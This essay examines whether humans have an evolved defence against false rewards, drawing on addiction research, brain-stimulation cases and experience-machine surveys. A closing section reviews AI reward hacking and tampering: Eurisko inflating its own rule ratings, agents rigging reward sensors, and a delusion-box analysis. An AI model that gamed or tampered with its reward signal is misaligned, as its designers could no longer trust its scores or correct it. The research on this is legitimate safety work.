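The soldiers had used the drug in unusual conditions. Heroin in Vietnam was about 90% pure and cost around $6 a day, so men could smoke it in cigarettes, and only 9% of opiate users injected. Most used it less than daily and for under a year. At home, a $20 bag was about 10% pure, and injecting was the only economical way to take it. The veterans had also left the places and companions they associated with the drug. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other American patients,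 so military service gave them no special resistance.

Still, the veterans had not forgotten the reward, and most said that heroin was easy to get where they lived. When Robins asked why they didn't use it, they mainly mentioned fear of addiction, damage to their health, arrest, and disapproval from friends and family. A man can foresee these consequences without noticing that heroin's pleasure has no benefit behind it.

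The veterans' use of other drugs is harder to reconcile with a general safeguard. They kept using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at about the same rates as in Vietnam. About a quarter had been heavy drinkers with symptoms before the war, and this fell to a sixth in Vietnam, where the army restricted alcohol. Three years after they came home, alcohol abuse was a major problem for more than a third, and especially for men who had used heroin. A safeguard trained to reject false rewards should have reduced their drinking as well. These men seem to have taken whichever drug was cheaper and more acceptable.

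When the usual obstacles to using heroin disappeared during the war, many more people tried it. Only 1.5% of the people in Anthony's household survey had ever tried heroin, compared with a third of the soldiers within about a year. Price and purity can't account for the whole difference, because the soldiers were young men who were bored, homesick and sometimes frightened. But whatever protects most Americans from heroin evidently depends a good deal on circumstances.

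### Recovery without treatment

The psychologist Gene Heyman argues that the veterans were not very exceptional, because most addicted people eventually stop. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, fitted a simple curve to Lopez-Quintero's data on how long dependence lasts. If the same fraction of the remaining cases recovers each year, the share still dependent after t years is

(1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time in which half of them recover. He found half-lives of 4 years for cocaine, 6 for cannabis and 16 for alcohol. This means that each year about 16% of the people still dependent on cocaine recover, compared with 11% for cannabis and 4% for alcohol. Since dependence on illegal drugs typically begins at about 20, most cases are over by 30.

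In the same survey, only 16% of currently dependent people were receiving any treatment, even counting self-help groups. Most of those who recovered must therefore have done so without professional help. Former users often told researchers they had wanted to be better parents or to stop embarrassing their families. People with a spouse, more education or a higher income were more likely to quit, and so were people who feared the courts. Cause and effect are uncertain, because drug use can also end marriages and lead to job loss.

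Heyman points out that if years of drug use steadily destroyed the ability to stop, the yearly rate of recovery should have fallen, and it didn't. The rate should also have fallen if some people found quitting much easier than others, because they would have quit first, leaving those who found it harder. Perhaps growing older, with the jobs and children that come with it, offset both effects.

*Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* reports that in national surveys, 77% and 86% of people who had once been addicted said they had had no problem with drugs or alcohol in the past year. It says doctors are more pessimistic because clinics mostly see the people who still have problems, many of whom have other psychiatric disorders, and because 40–60% of treated patients relapse.

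The surveys may err in the other direction and overstate recovery. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) object in *Addiction as a brain disease revised* that many of the people counted as recovered were never seriously addicted. They cite a study that interviewed people twice, five years apart, about whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. The answer should never change from yes to no. Among people recruited in treatment units, about 90% of women and 95% of men kept the diagnosis, but in a general sample only about 30% of women and 65% of men did. A survey can therefore record a false recovery when someone with a mild case loses the diagnosis just by answering differently.

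Deaths also inflate recovery rates. Suppose that of 100 people addicted to heroin, 20 die, 50 recover and 30 keep using. In a survey of the survivors, the recovery rate would be 62.5%, although only 50% of the original group recovered. Heyman thinks there were too few dead or missing users to change his curves much. That is plausible for cannabis, but his curves leave out opioids. Heilig and colleagues put the death rate of people with opioid addiction at about 15 times that of the general population, and report that fewer than 30% of the survivors are stably abstinent after 10 to 30 years.

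*Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports somewhat better results from an Australian study that followed people with heroin dependence for 18–20 years. The proportion who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% to 24.4%, with almost all the improvement in the first 11 years. A month without heroin is a much easier standard to meet than stable abstinence, so the two results are compatible.

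Recovery from heavy drinking often means moderate drinking. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* compares people by the time since their dependence began:

| Status in the past year | Began within 5 years | Began 20 or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Still dependent | 64.9% | 6.9% |
| Abstinent or drinking at low risk | 6.0% | 61.0% |
| In between | 29.1% | 32.1% |

Among people who had never had treatment, 20.2% now drank at low-risk levels and 12.4% abstained. Someone who enjoys two glasses of wine after years of alcoholism has regained control over drinking without rejecting the reward.

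The timing is also evidence against a safeguard. A person dependent on cocaine may take it hundreds of times a year, so if dependence has a half-life of four years, a detector typically has a very large number of doses to learn from before the person stops. A safeguard that slow would have done little for an ancestor whose children needed food that winter. It could still work faster in people who never become dependent, but these data don't cover them.

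### Money against cocaine

Laboratory studies can vary the alternatives to a drug while holding the drug constant. In an experiment that the psychologist Carl Hart and his colleagues published in 2000, six regular users of smoked cocaine lived on a research ward. Each day they sampled a dose, then chose five times between another dose and $5, which was cash on some days and a shopping voucher on others. They chose the larger doses less often when the alternative was cash.

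Hart told *The New York Times* in 2013 that participants usually kept smoking when the dose was high but often took $5 instead when it was smaller. When he raised the offer to $20, every user of cocaine or methamphetamine took the money, though they had to wait weeks to receive it. None of the participants was seeking treatment.

The experiments disprove the idea that an addicted person must take any drug within reach. But they involved few people, and the participants knew the study would end and could use cocaine again afterwards. Cash may have worked better than vouchers partly because it can also buy cocaine. The effect of dose resembles the result with mice offered longer brain stimulation, and counts against a check on benefits for the same reason.

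Contingency management applies the same principle as a treatment, by rewarding patients for negative drug tests. In a 1994 trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues, 40 patients dependent on cocaine received counselling and gave urine samples three times a week for 12 weeks. Half of them could also earn vouchers. The first negative sample earned $2.50, and each consecutive one after that earned $1.25 more than the last, so the 36th was worth $46.25. Three negative samples in a row brought a $10 bonus, and a positive sample reset the value to $2.50. A patient whose samples were all negative earned $997.50. The longest period of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and 6.0 without.

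In 1996, Kenneth Silverman and colleagues tested whether vouchers help patients simply by improving their lives. The 37 patients were receiving methadone for heroin addiction and also used cocaine. One group earned vouchers for cocaine-free samples, while the other received vouchers on a matching schedule regardless of their results. Nine patients in the first group (47%) stayed off cocaine for at least seven weeks. Only one patient in the second group stayed off it for more than two weeks.

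The amount matters as well. In 1999 Silverman's team offered patients who had not responded to vouchers up to $3,480, up to $382 or nothing for abstaining from cocaine in different nine-week periods. With the largest offer, 45% stopped using cocaine for at least four weeks, compared with one patient at the middle level and none without payment. More than half of the patients kept using cocaine even when it meant losing a considerable sum, so sensitivity to incentives has limits.

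Much of the benefit disappears when the payments stop. A 2021 meta-analysis by Meredith Ginley and colleagues covered 23 trials with drug tests up to a year after treatment. Patients who had received incentives had about 1.2 times the odds of abstinence, a real but small advantage. Many patients abstained while the vouchers lasted because they had something else to want, not because they had learned anything new about whether cocaine's pleasure was genuine.

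### Choice or disease

In 1997, Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, declared addiction a brain disease, partly in response to the belief that addicted people were merely weak or immoral. *Why our brains are wired for addiction* (Williams, 2025) quotes the addiction researcher Keith Humphreys, who holds a version of this view and says we have "an old brain in a new environment". Humphreys's explanation is the hijack hypothesis.

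Brain imaging is the best-known evidence that addiction is a disease. People with addictions tend to have weaker dopamine function after long use, and altered activity in frontal regions that help control behaviour. Heyman replies that these studies compare different people at one time, so they can't show that the changes cause addiction. Heilig and colleagues largely accept this about human imaging, but point to animal experiments that can test causes.

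Some evidence about causes also comes from humans. In 2007 Nasir Naqvi and colleagues studied 69 smokers with brain damage. Thirteen people with damage to the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, quit smoking, and 12 of them did so easily, immediately and without craving. Only four of the 19 who quit after damage elsewhere did so in this way.

Medicines can have the opposite effect and cause compulsive behaviour. Some patients with Parkinson's disease take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors. In a 2010 survey of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 17.1% of those taking these drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour, compared with 6.9% of those not taking them.

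Heyman doesn't deny that addiction depends on the brain, since all choices do. His own explanation is that people compare the options in front of them and neglect how today's choice changes tomorrow's options. An invented example shows how this can trap someone. Let x be the share of recent days on which a person used a drug. A day with the drug feels worth 9 − 6x and a day without it 7 − 6x. The drug is 2 better on any given day, whatever x is. But every use lowers the value of all days, so the average day is worth

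x(9 − 6x) + (1 − x)(7 − 6x) = 7 − 4x

In this example, someone who abstains gets a reward of 7, while someone who uses daily gets 3. A person who picks the better option each morning therefore ends up with less than half of what abstinence would bring. A safeguard would find no error in the daily comparison, because the drug really is the more rewarding choice that day. The person can escape by using foresight to compare months instead of days, or by acquiring something that makes sober days better.

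The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Heilig and colleagues reject the claim that addicted people cannot do otherwise, and describe addiction as a disorder of preferences in which people overvalue immediate rewards. They cite an experiment from 1940 in which chimpanzees dependent on morphine normally chose a banana over the drug, but chose morphine during withdrawal. They still disagree with Heyman about whether a normal brain is responding to bad options or altered circuits make bad choices more likely even when good options are available. The evidence for altered circuits is strongest for opioids, where long-term medication greatly improves survival. The evidence for ordinary choice is strongest among people with mild or moderate problems, who make up most of the survey cases. (Both sides accept that genes contribute.)

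Neither account includes an evolved detector of false rewards. Humans might still have one that heavy drug use disables, much as heavy drinking seems to weaken the flushing reaction. If so, the drug should no longer appeal to people who recover. Naqvi's patients describe something like this, but they had lost brain tissue. Many ordinary ex-smokers still want a cigarette years later but don't smoke.

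### Electrodes in human brains

A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains, as Olds and Milner's rats did. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients at Tulane University in New Orleans from the 1950s on. In 1963 he described two men who carried devices with buttons that stimulated different brain regions. One, who had narcolepsy, used the button for the septal area to keep himself awake, and said the feeling was sexual. The other, who had epilepsy, found septal stimulation the most pleasant. But he pressed another button more often, even though it frustrated him, because it made him feel he was about to recall a memory that he could never quite grasp.

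A third patient, known as B-19, was a young gay man whose sexual orientation Heath was trying to change, which doctors now consider abusive. He pressed his button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away.

Heath's reports are weak evidence of what most people would do. The patients were ill, the sessions were short, and Heath expected stimulation to be pleasurable. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has questioned whether the electrodes produced much pleasure or mainly a desire to press again. If Berridge is right, the second man's fruitless pressing is a clear case of wanting without liking.

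Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a longer case in 1986. Surgeons had given a woman with chronic pain an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She found that the stimulation could also produce erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself throughout the day at about 75% of the maximum strength, with frequent short bursts at full strength. She neglected her family and personal hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. She also tampered with the device to make it stronger.

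Electrical stimulation has no taste and need not cause illness, so it doesn't trigger the narrow aversions that protect people from poisons. It doesn't fill the stomach either, and if the patient developed tolerance, it did not stop her. One patient can't establish how others would respond, and doctors are more likely to publish a striking case than an uneventful one. Most people with brain implants for pain or Parkinson's disease don't behave as she did, but their surgeons aim to relieve symptoms and avoid producing pleasure.

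The woman understood what was happening to her. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

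## Why most people refuse before they try

The woman with the electrode in her thalamus had felt the stimulation before she tried to limit it. Most people never try heroin at all, although nearly everyone has heard that it feels extremely good. Some never get the chance, but many who could get it still refuse. They have never felt the drug's reward, so they cannot have checked it against a real benefit. If a safeguard is at work here, it has to respond to a description of the drug alone.

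### Judging a drug by present goals

Foresight is a simpler explanation. Suppose a friend offers a woman heroin. She expects it to feel wonderful, but she also expects that in a year she might care about little else. The person she would become might not mind, but she has to decide using the goals she has today. She wants to keep her job and raise her children, so she sees addiction as a loss. PlatypusNinja's paperclip machine turned down endless happiness for the same reason.

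Tomasik thinks the crucial difference is whether an agent evaluates an action before or after taking it. He applies this to parents, whose goals he represents as their own happiness plus half the happiness of each child.

An invented example shows how much the timing matters. Happiness runs from 0 to 10, and a parent counts each child's happiness at half weight. If the parent is at 5 and two children are at 6, the parent's total is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. A machine that creates perfect illusions would raise the parent to 10, but the neglected children might fall to 0, which makes the total 10. Beforehand, the machine therefore looks slightly worse than ordinary life. Once inside, the parent would believe that the children were also perfectly happy, and would score the same situation as 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. A parent who started at 2 would accept the machine even beforehand, because the total in ordinary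 life would be only 8.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who bases much of his work on neuroscience, explains why people feel little desire for a drug they haven't tried. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he divides a learner into an agent with desires and a simple process that edits those desires. When a reward is better or worse than expected, the process changes how appealing the agent finds whatever it was thinking about. This happens only when the agent actually gets a reward, not when it merely learns about one. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved.

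Even detailed knowledge of the brain needn't make someone want to stimulate it. A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward, and may learn years later that certain nerve signals predict it too. By then candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error left to learn from, and the nerve signals don't become attractive. This is the same effect as blocking in rats. Byrnes thinks almost everyone has a weak desire to feel good, other things being equal, but other desires compete with it.

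This account explains indifference better than refusal. Someone who felt nothing about cocaine might accept it out of politeness. People who refuse presumably think of things they already dislike, such as debt, arrest or an addicted neighbour. The prospect of harm can therefore influence them more than the prospect of pleasure, even when they know of both only from hearsay.

Still, hearing about a pleasure can influence people. In 1989, Bruce Christiansen and colleagues reported that young adolescents' beliefs about alcohol, such as that it makes people more sociable, helped to predict which of them would start problem drinking within a year. Animals can also want something before they have enjoyed it. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes rats that were given very concentrated salt, which they normally find unpleasant, the first time they were short of salt. Their brains showed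 the activity that goes with wanting, although they had never enjoyed salt that strong. Selection has prepared rats for salt shortages, but there was no selection pressure for people to want cocaine before trying it, so people mostly try a new drug out of curiosity or because friends recommend it.

### A disagreement about cocaine

In a 2025 discussion with Byrnes in the comments under one of his posts, a reader pointed out that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made them feel they had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The reader asked what kind of learning could produce such a refusal.

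Byrnes replied that nobody is born wanting to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician more likely wants to satisfy curiosity and win admiration, so whether they would take the pill should depend on what it provides. He guessed that mathematicians would gladly take one that led them to solve another important problem and be admired for it. They would refuse a false memory of the proof, and also a pill that supplied only the good feeling, because it would remind them of cocaine. If someone secretly told them the proof and let them take the credit, at least some would agree.

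The reader argued instead that an agent that learned only from its own reward would, as it became cleverer, lose interest in the reward button and turn its attention to the wire behind it. Since people don't want cocaine, something other than their own learning must have made them care about the real world, and the reader thought it was evolution. People can choose between outcomes that they expect to feel identical. If one button made a rabbit vanish painlessly, another made it vanish in pain, and both then erased the presser's memory of it, most people would press the first.

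Byrnes accepted that people choose this way but denied that their choice needs a special explanation. People judge a plan by their current values, which don't yet favour cocaine. A first dose would change those values and make them want more.

Another commenter came closer to proposing a general safeguard, suggesting that evolution had a long time to work and might have complicated the brain's wiring and learning rules to prevent the most damaging kinds of false reward. Byrnes knew of no example. He thought selection could have solved such problems in the ancestral environment by changing what people find rewarding, which would produce narrow aversions.

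The two explanations differ on what should happen after the first dose. If evolution has attached people firmly to real outcomes, much of their reluctance should survive an enjoyable trial, whereas it should weaken if they refuse only because their values haven't changed yet. Byrnes's wording seems too strong for most users, since most people who try cocaine never become dependent. Many of the Vietnam veterans had enjoyed heroin for months and still avoided it at home because they feared addiction. They may have come to value the drug more, but not above everything else.

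Evolution may still contribute to the refusal. Parents who turn down heroin for their children's sake do so out of an attachment that selection certainly favoured. But that attachment evolved because children need care. Parents might turn down a job on an oil rig for the same reason, that it would interfere with caring for their children, and this doesn't involve any test of whether the pleasure is genuine.

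### Does refusal follow information?

If people refuse drugs because of what they expect to happen, refusals should become more common when bad news about a drug spreads, whereas a safeguard that responded to false pleasure itself should not change with the news. Since 1975, the University of Michigan has surveyed American pupils in their last year of school about drugs, in a study called Monitoring the Future. The table shows how many saw "great risk" in using cannabis regularly, or in trying cocaine or ecstasy once or twice.

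| Drug and year | Saw great risk | Used it in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Cannabis, 1978 | 35% | 50.2% |
| Cannabis, 1992 | 77% | 21.9% |
| Cannabis, 2019 | 30% | 35.7% |
| Cocaine, 1986 | 34% | 12.7% |
| Cocaine, 1991 | 59% | 3.5% |
| Ecstasy, 2001 | 46% | 9.2% |
| Ecstasy, 2003 | 56% | 4.5% |

Cocaine is the most informative case. In June 1986 the basketball player Len Bias died after taking it, two days after the Boston Celtics drafted him. By the next spring, the share of pupils who saw great risk in trying cocaine had risen from 34% to 48%, and use had begun to fall steeply. A drop in supply can't explain the fall, because the share who said cocaine was easy to get rose from 52% in 1986 to 59% in 1989. Jerald Bachman, Lloyd Johnston and Patrick O'Malley concluded in 1990 that disapproval and beliefs about risk had reduced demand.

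These surveys can't fully separate cause from effect, because pupils who have decided against a drug may describe it as dangerous to justify the decision. Perceived risk also isn't the only influence on cannabis use, since pupils in 2019 were less worried about the drug than pupils in 1978 but used it less. Teenagers now go out less and smoke less tobacco, which may have reduced their opportunities to use cannabis.

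Drugs have often spread before people knew about the harm. American adults smoked an average of 54 cigarettes each in 1900 and more than 4,300 in 1963, the year before the Surgeon General's report linked smoking to lung cancer. The proportion of adults who smoke has since fallen from 42% to about 11%, although nicotine's effect on the brain has not changed. Taxes and smoking bans contributed, but the economist Damien de Walque found that smoking declined earlier and faster among college graduates once news of the dangers began to circulate in the 1950s.

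Cocaine's reputation changed in a similar way. A 1980 psychiatric textbook stated that taking cocaine no more than two or three times a week caused no serious problems. Purdue Pharma introduced the opioid OxyContin in 1996 and told doctors that fewer than 1% of patients would become addicted. Annual sales rose from $48 million to more than $1 billion by 2000. Johnston describes a "grace period" in which rumours of a new drug's benefits spread faster than evidence of its harm.

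People also learn from the drug users around them. Andrew Golub and Bruce Johnson reported in 1997 that the share of young people arrested in Manhattan who tested positive for cocaine fell from about 70% in the late 1980s to 22% in 1996. These young people had watched crack ruin older relatives and neighbours, and "crackhead" had become an insult. But they kept smoking cannabis, so they had learned to avoid one drug without becoming warier of false pleasure in general.

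Some people object more to how a drug is taken than to the drug itself. During the 1990s, dealers in the United States began to sell heroin pure enough to snort. The share of high school seniors who had used heroin in the past year rose from 0.4% in 1991 to 1.5% in 2000, so fear of needles had probably kept some students from trying it.

Official warnings have worked much less well than these events. In 2004, Steven West and Keri O'Neal combined 11 studies of D.A.R.E., a programme in which American police officers taught children about drugs, and found almost no effect on drug use. A federal advertising campaign against cannabis, which had cost about $1 billion by 2004, didn't reduce its use either. Most of the children must already have known that adults considered drugs dangerous. They may not have believed the adults, but a famous athlete's death or an uncle's addiction is harder to dismiss.

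### The experience machine

Heroin is both a false pleasure and a danger, so drug surveys cannot show whether people object to the falseness or the danger. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) uses a thought experiment that removes most of the danger. He asks readers to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and took this as a sign that they care about more than how their experiences feel from the inside.

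A commenter under *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* speculated that the refusal may have an evolved cause. People with a vivid imagination could lose themselves in daydreams, so the brain may have acquired a fail-safe that checks whether a pleasure has a real or an imaginary source. This is the nearest thing to a proposal for a general safeguard that works before the first trial. But such a fail-safe should make people reject the machine however an experimenter words the question, and their answers vary greatly with the wording.

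Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 students Nozick's question, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had asked readers to ignore such responsibilities.

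Weijers then wrote a version about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. This time 55% of roughly 80 students thought Boris should choose the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers divides the increase of about 40 percentage points into three parts. Removing distracting details added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and making neither option the status quo added 12.

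In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by telling 72 American students to imagine that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave. The figure was 50% among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13% among those told they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13% figure, which makes people look much more attached to the status quo than they were. About half wanted to leave for an unknown life, which suggests that familiarity was not all that mattered. The percentages are very rough, because each group had only 24 students. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

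Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students might have wanted to stay because leaving would mean losing their friends and family. Weijers tested whether relationships mattered by surveying Americans he recruited online. Of 140 people, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. He told another group of 101 that all their family and friends had decided to enter machines of their own, and that they would have no further contact with them whichever option they chose. In that group, 68% accepted. Many participants evidently preferred reality because of the people in it.

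People who had recently felt depressed were also more willing to plug in. Weijers warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could be due to chance. We would expect the same result from the example of the parent, since an unhappy person gives up less by plugging in.

Several of these versions offered more pleasure inside the machine than outside it, so people who value reality could still have thought the extra pleasure was worth losing it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked which one a character named Boris should choose. Of 81 people, 73 (90%) said the real one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the study is badly flawed because participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. But participants also explained their answers,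 and Rowland reports that only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

| Version | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original question | 79 | 16% |
| Stranger who has lived half in each, with more pleasure in the machine | About 80 | 55% |
| Already inside, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Permanent place for oneself | 140 | 42% |
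| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |
| Two equally happy lives for a stranger | 81 | 10% |

Concern for reality, attachment to the status quo and distrust of the story all seem to contribute. The last row is good evidence that most people prefer a real life when choosing it requires no sacrifice, but many will give it up for enough pleasure or to escape a bad enough life. Training in philosophy doesn't make the answers much more consistent. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr reports evidence that philosophers are not immune to such biases. In his study, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misunderstood or rejected the story, compared with 39% of other people. Some participants also refused the machine for themselves but would have advised a stranger to enter it.

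The version of the thought experiment most like a drug replaces the machine with a pill. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of participants accepted an experience machine, while 53% accepted a pill that provided pleasant experiences. People who take the pill stay among their friends and can still perceive the world, so it threatens fewer of their goals. But its pleasure is just as unearned, so a check for false pleasure should have led people to reject both.

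All these answers are hypothetical. The commenter who proposed the fail-safe thought that what people say they would do is almost worthless, and gave the online game *World of Warcraft* as an example of something many players can't resist. If this is right, the surveys exaggerate how many people would refuse a working machine, which makes them even weaker evidence for a safeguard.

### Moral condemnation of drugs

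Many people who refuse drugs also think it is wrong for anyone else to take them. Some feel disgust at the idea, even when the user harms nobody. This might be a safeguard against counterfeit reward that people also apply to others, but there is a rival explanation.

Robert Kurzban, Amber Dukes and Jason Weeden proposed in 2010 that opposition to drugs is partly about sex. People associate recreational drugs with parties and casual sex. Someone who invests heavily in one long-term partner has more to lose where casual sex is common, because the partner may stray or leave. Such a person can benefit from rules that make a promiscuous lifestyle harder, as drug laws may, and can support those rules without being aware of the motive.

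Kurzban and colleagues surveyed 987 people, some students and others recruited online. Attitudes to sex predicted views on drugs better than political ideology or personality did. When the researchers took sexual attitudes into account, the link between political ideology and views on drugs nearly disappeared. This would be surprising if people opposed drugs because of general principles about authority or freedom.

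In 2013 Katinka Quintelier and colleagues found a similar relationship among about 1,000 people in Belgium, the Netherlands and Japan. In 2021 Annika Karinen and colleagues studied 8,118 Finnish twins and siblings. They estimated that genes accounted for 53% of the variation in condemnation of drugs and 46% of the variation in openness to uncommitted sex. About three quarters of the association between the two was genetic.

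The correlation is therefore well established, but its cause isn't. The same genes might make some people cautious about both sex and drugs, even if condemning drugs isn't a strategy to control other people's behaviour. Genetic studies of addiction found a similar overlap between drug problems, risk-taking and number of sexual partners. Religious upbringing could also produce both attitudes, although the twin results make shared upbringing a less likely explanation. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that changed people's beliefs about whether a drug leads to casual sex and then measured how strongly they condemned the drug.

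Condemnation also depends on what the drug is used for. In a January 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of American adults wanted cannabis to be legal for both medical and recreational use, and a further 32% wanted it legal for medical use only. The second group's position resembles an objection to reward without benefit, but Kurzban's theory also predicts it, because a patient who takes cannabis for back pain poses little threat to other people's marriages.

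## Artificial agents and the design of reward signals

AI researchers have studied when a real machine, unlike PlatypusNinja's imaginary paperclip machine, would turn down a counterfeit reward. Unlike psychologists, they can give an agent a known goal, offer it a false reward, and repeat the experiment with a different design. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high numbers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. If the system does so by wireheading, they also call it reward tampering.

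### Would a machine protect its own goal?

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems will try to protect both their goals and the systems that measure their success. His example is a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible and which counts its wins in memory. It could raise the count without playing, but it would reject this change because it would foresee that the change wins no games, just as the paperclip machine rejected its loop.

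Omohundro's argument depends on how the designers express the goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on the same paper, Omohundro (2009) says that a machine told to make the counter as large as possible would raise it directly, which he compares to an alcoholic taking a drink. A machine has a reason to leave the counter alone only if its goal concerns actual games.

It is hard to express a goal accurately. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler imagines a very intelligent machine that is meant to cool the planet. If its instructions are to minimise the readings on a set of thermometers, it can satisfy them by putting the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Tyler concludes that a machine needs both an accurate goal and the habit of judging changes by its present goal, and that the main difficulty is giving it an accurate goal.

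Designers could instead make the machine feel something like revulsion at the thought of changing its own reward system. Omohundro and Tyler both expect this to fail, because a clever machine could build or hire another agent to make the change. People get around a narrow aversion in a similar way when they inject a drug that tastes bitter.

Yampolskiy's 2014 paper *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* argued that wireheading remained an unsolved problem, although many researchers believed that sufficiently intelligent machines would choose not to do it. He pointed out that an agent often can't know what a change will do to it. Even if it judged changes to its reward function correctly 99% of the time, a machine making trillions of decisions a second would make a mistake almost immediately. This calculation assumes that the machine constantly considers such changes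 and acts on its best guess. A machine that refused every change it didn't fully understand would make far fewer mistakes, but it would also miss useful improvements.

Yampolskiy's historical examples come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could rewrite its own rules for making discoveries, and it rated each rule by how often the rule contributed to good results. One rule only searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among the rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. On another occasion, Eurisko began to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, then did nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat solved the problem by putting the code that judged success where Eurisko couldn't change it. Both are cases of counterfeit reward, but they don't refute Omohundro, because Eurisko had no way to predict the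 consequences of its changes.

Humans can foresee such consequences, and some take addictive drugs anyway. *AI prediction case study 5* tests Omohundro's wider thesis on humans and finds that they fit it badly, because they don't consistently maximise anything and seldom try to become more rational. This is consistent with Omohundro's remark in a 2007 talk that "Evolution only fixes the bugs that are currently being exploited." On this view, people should have defences against old and common threats but not against new drugs, as sark argued. Yampolskiy thinks that people are vulnerable because they have no fixed goal, and that a strong commitment, such as caring for a child, protects them. This fits the reasons former drug users give for quitting, but he has little direct evidence for it.

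### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what different kinds of agent would do with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent change its observations however it likes. They considered ideal agents with unlimited computing power, so none would miss the opportunity for lack of intelligence.

| Agent | What it seeks | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | High reward, which arrives with its observations | Yes |
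| Goal seeker | Observations showing that it has reached a goal | Yes |
| Prediction seeker | Observations that it can predict correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge seeker | Observations that teach it about the world | Not consistently |

Even the goal seeker is vulnerable to the box, because its goal is defined by what it observes, and a convincing picture of success meets that goal as well as real success does. The prediction seeker can use the box to make its observations perfectly predictable. The knowledge seeker learns nothing from a picture it composed itself, so it mostly ignores the box without needing any mechanism for recognising delusions.

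Other agents may have a weaker reason to avoid the box. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent needs accurate observations to plan its actions. If its rewards depend on those same observations, faking them also deprives the agent of information it needs to plan. But if the reward system has a separate camera, the agent can fake that camera's input and still see where it is going. Drugs often work in a similar way, since nicotine gives a person a false reward but leaves their perception accurate enough for them to buy more cigarettes.

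### Rewards that pass through a distortion

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with a short equation:

r = d(ř)

Here ř is the true reward, which a judge assigns after looking at the state of the world. The agent receives only r, the observed reward, and d is any distortion the agent has introduced. In chess, ř might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the sensors are accurate, r equals ř. If the agent rewires its sensors to always report 1, r is 1 after a loss as well as a win, so r alone can't distinguish them.

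An agent that only maximises r will choose the rewired sensors if it can. Everitt and Hutter show that an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers want can go wrong too. Suppose that it can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose the game. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being bad (−1) and 1/3 to its designers wanting it to lose (+1). It could lose on purpose and rig its sensors to report 1. A loss with a reward of 1 makes sense only if losing is the goal, so the agent would then become certain that losing was the goal. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position, and loses deliberately.

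Their solution is to make the agent compare two predictions about each state its action could lead to. One is the probability of each reward the sensors might report. The other is the probability that the state really deserves that reward, given the agent's beliefs about its task. The agent may act only if the two agree. With rigged sensors, a reported reward of 1 is certain, but the agent gives only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves it, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing with honest sensors is allowed, but its value is

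(2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3

which is worse than 0, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent with this rule values actions only for their expected effects on the world. They also ran a simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor. The sensors either reported the reward accurately, reversed it, always reported −3 or always reported 3. The reward-maximising agent always chose a sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, an agent with the rule could choose only states with accurate sensors.

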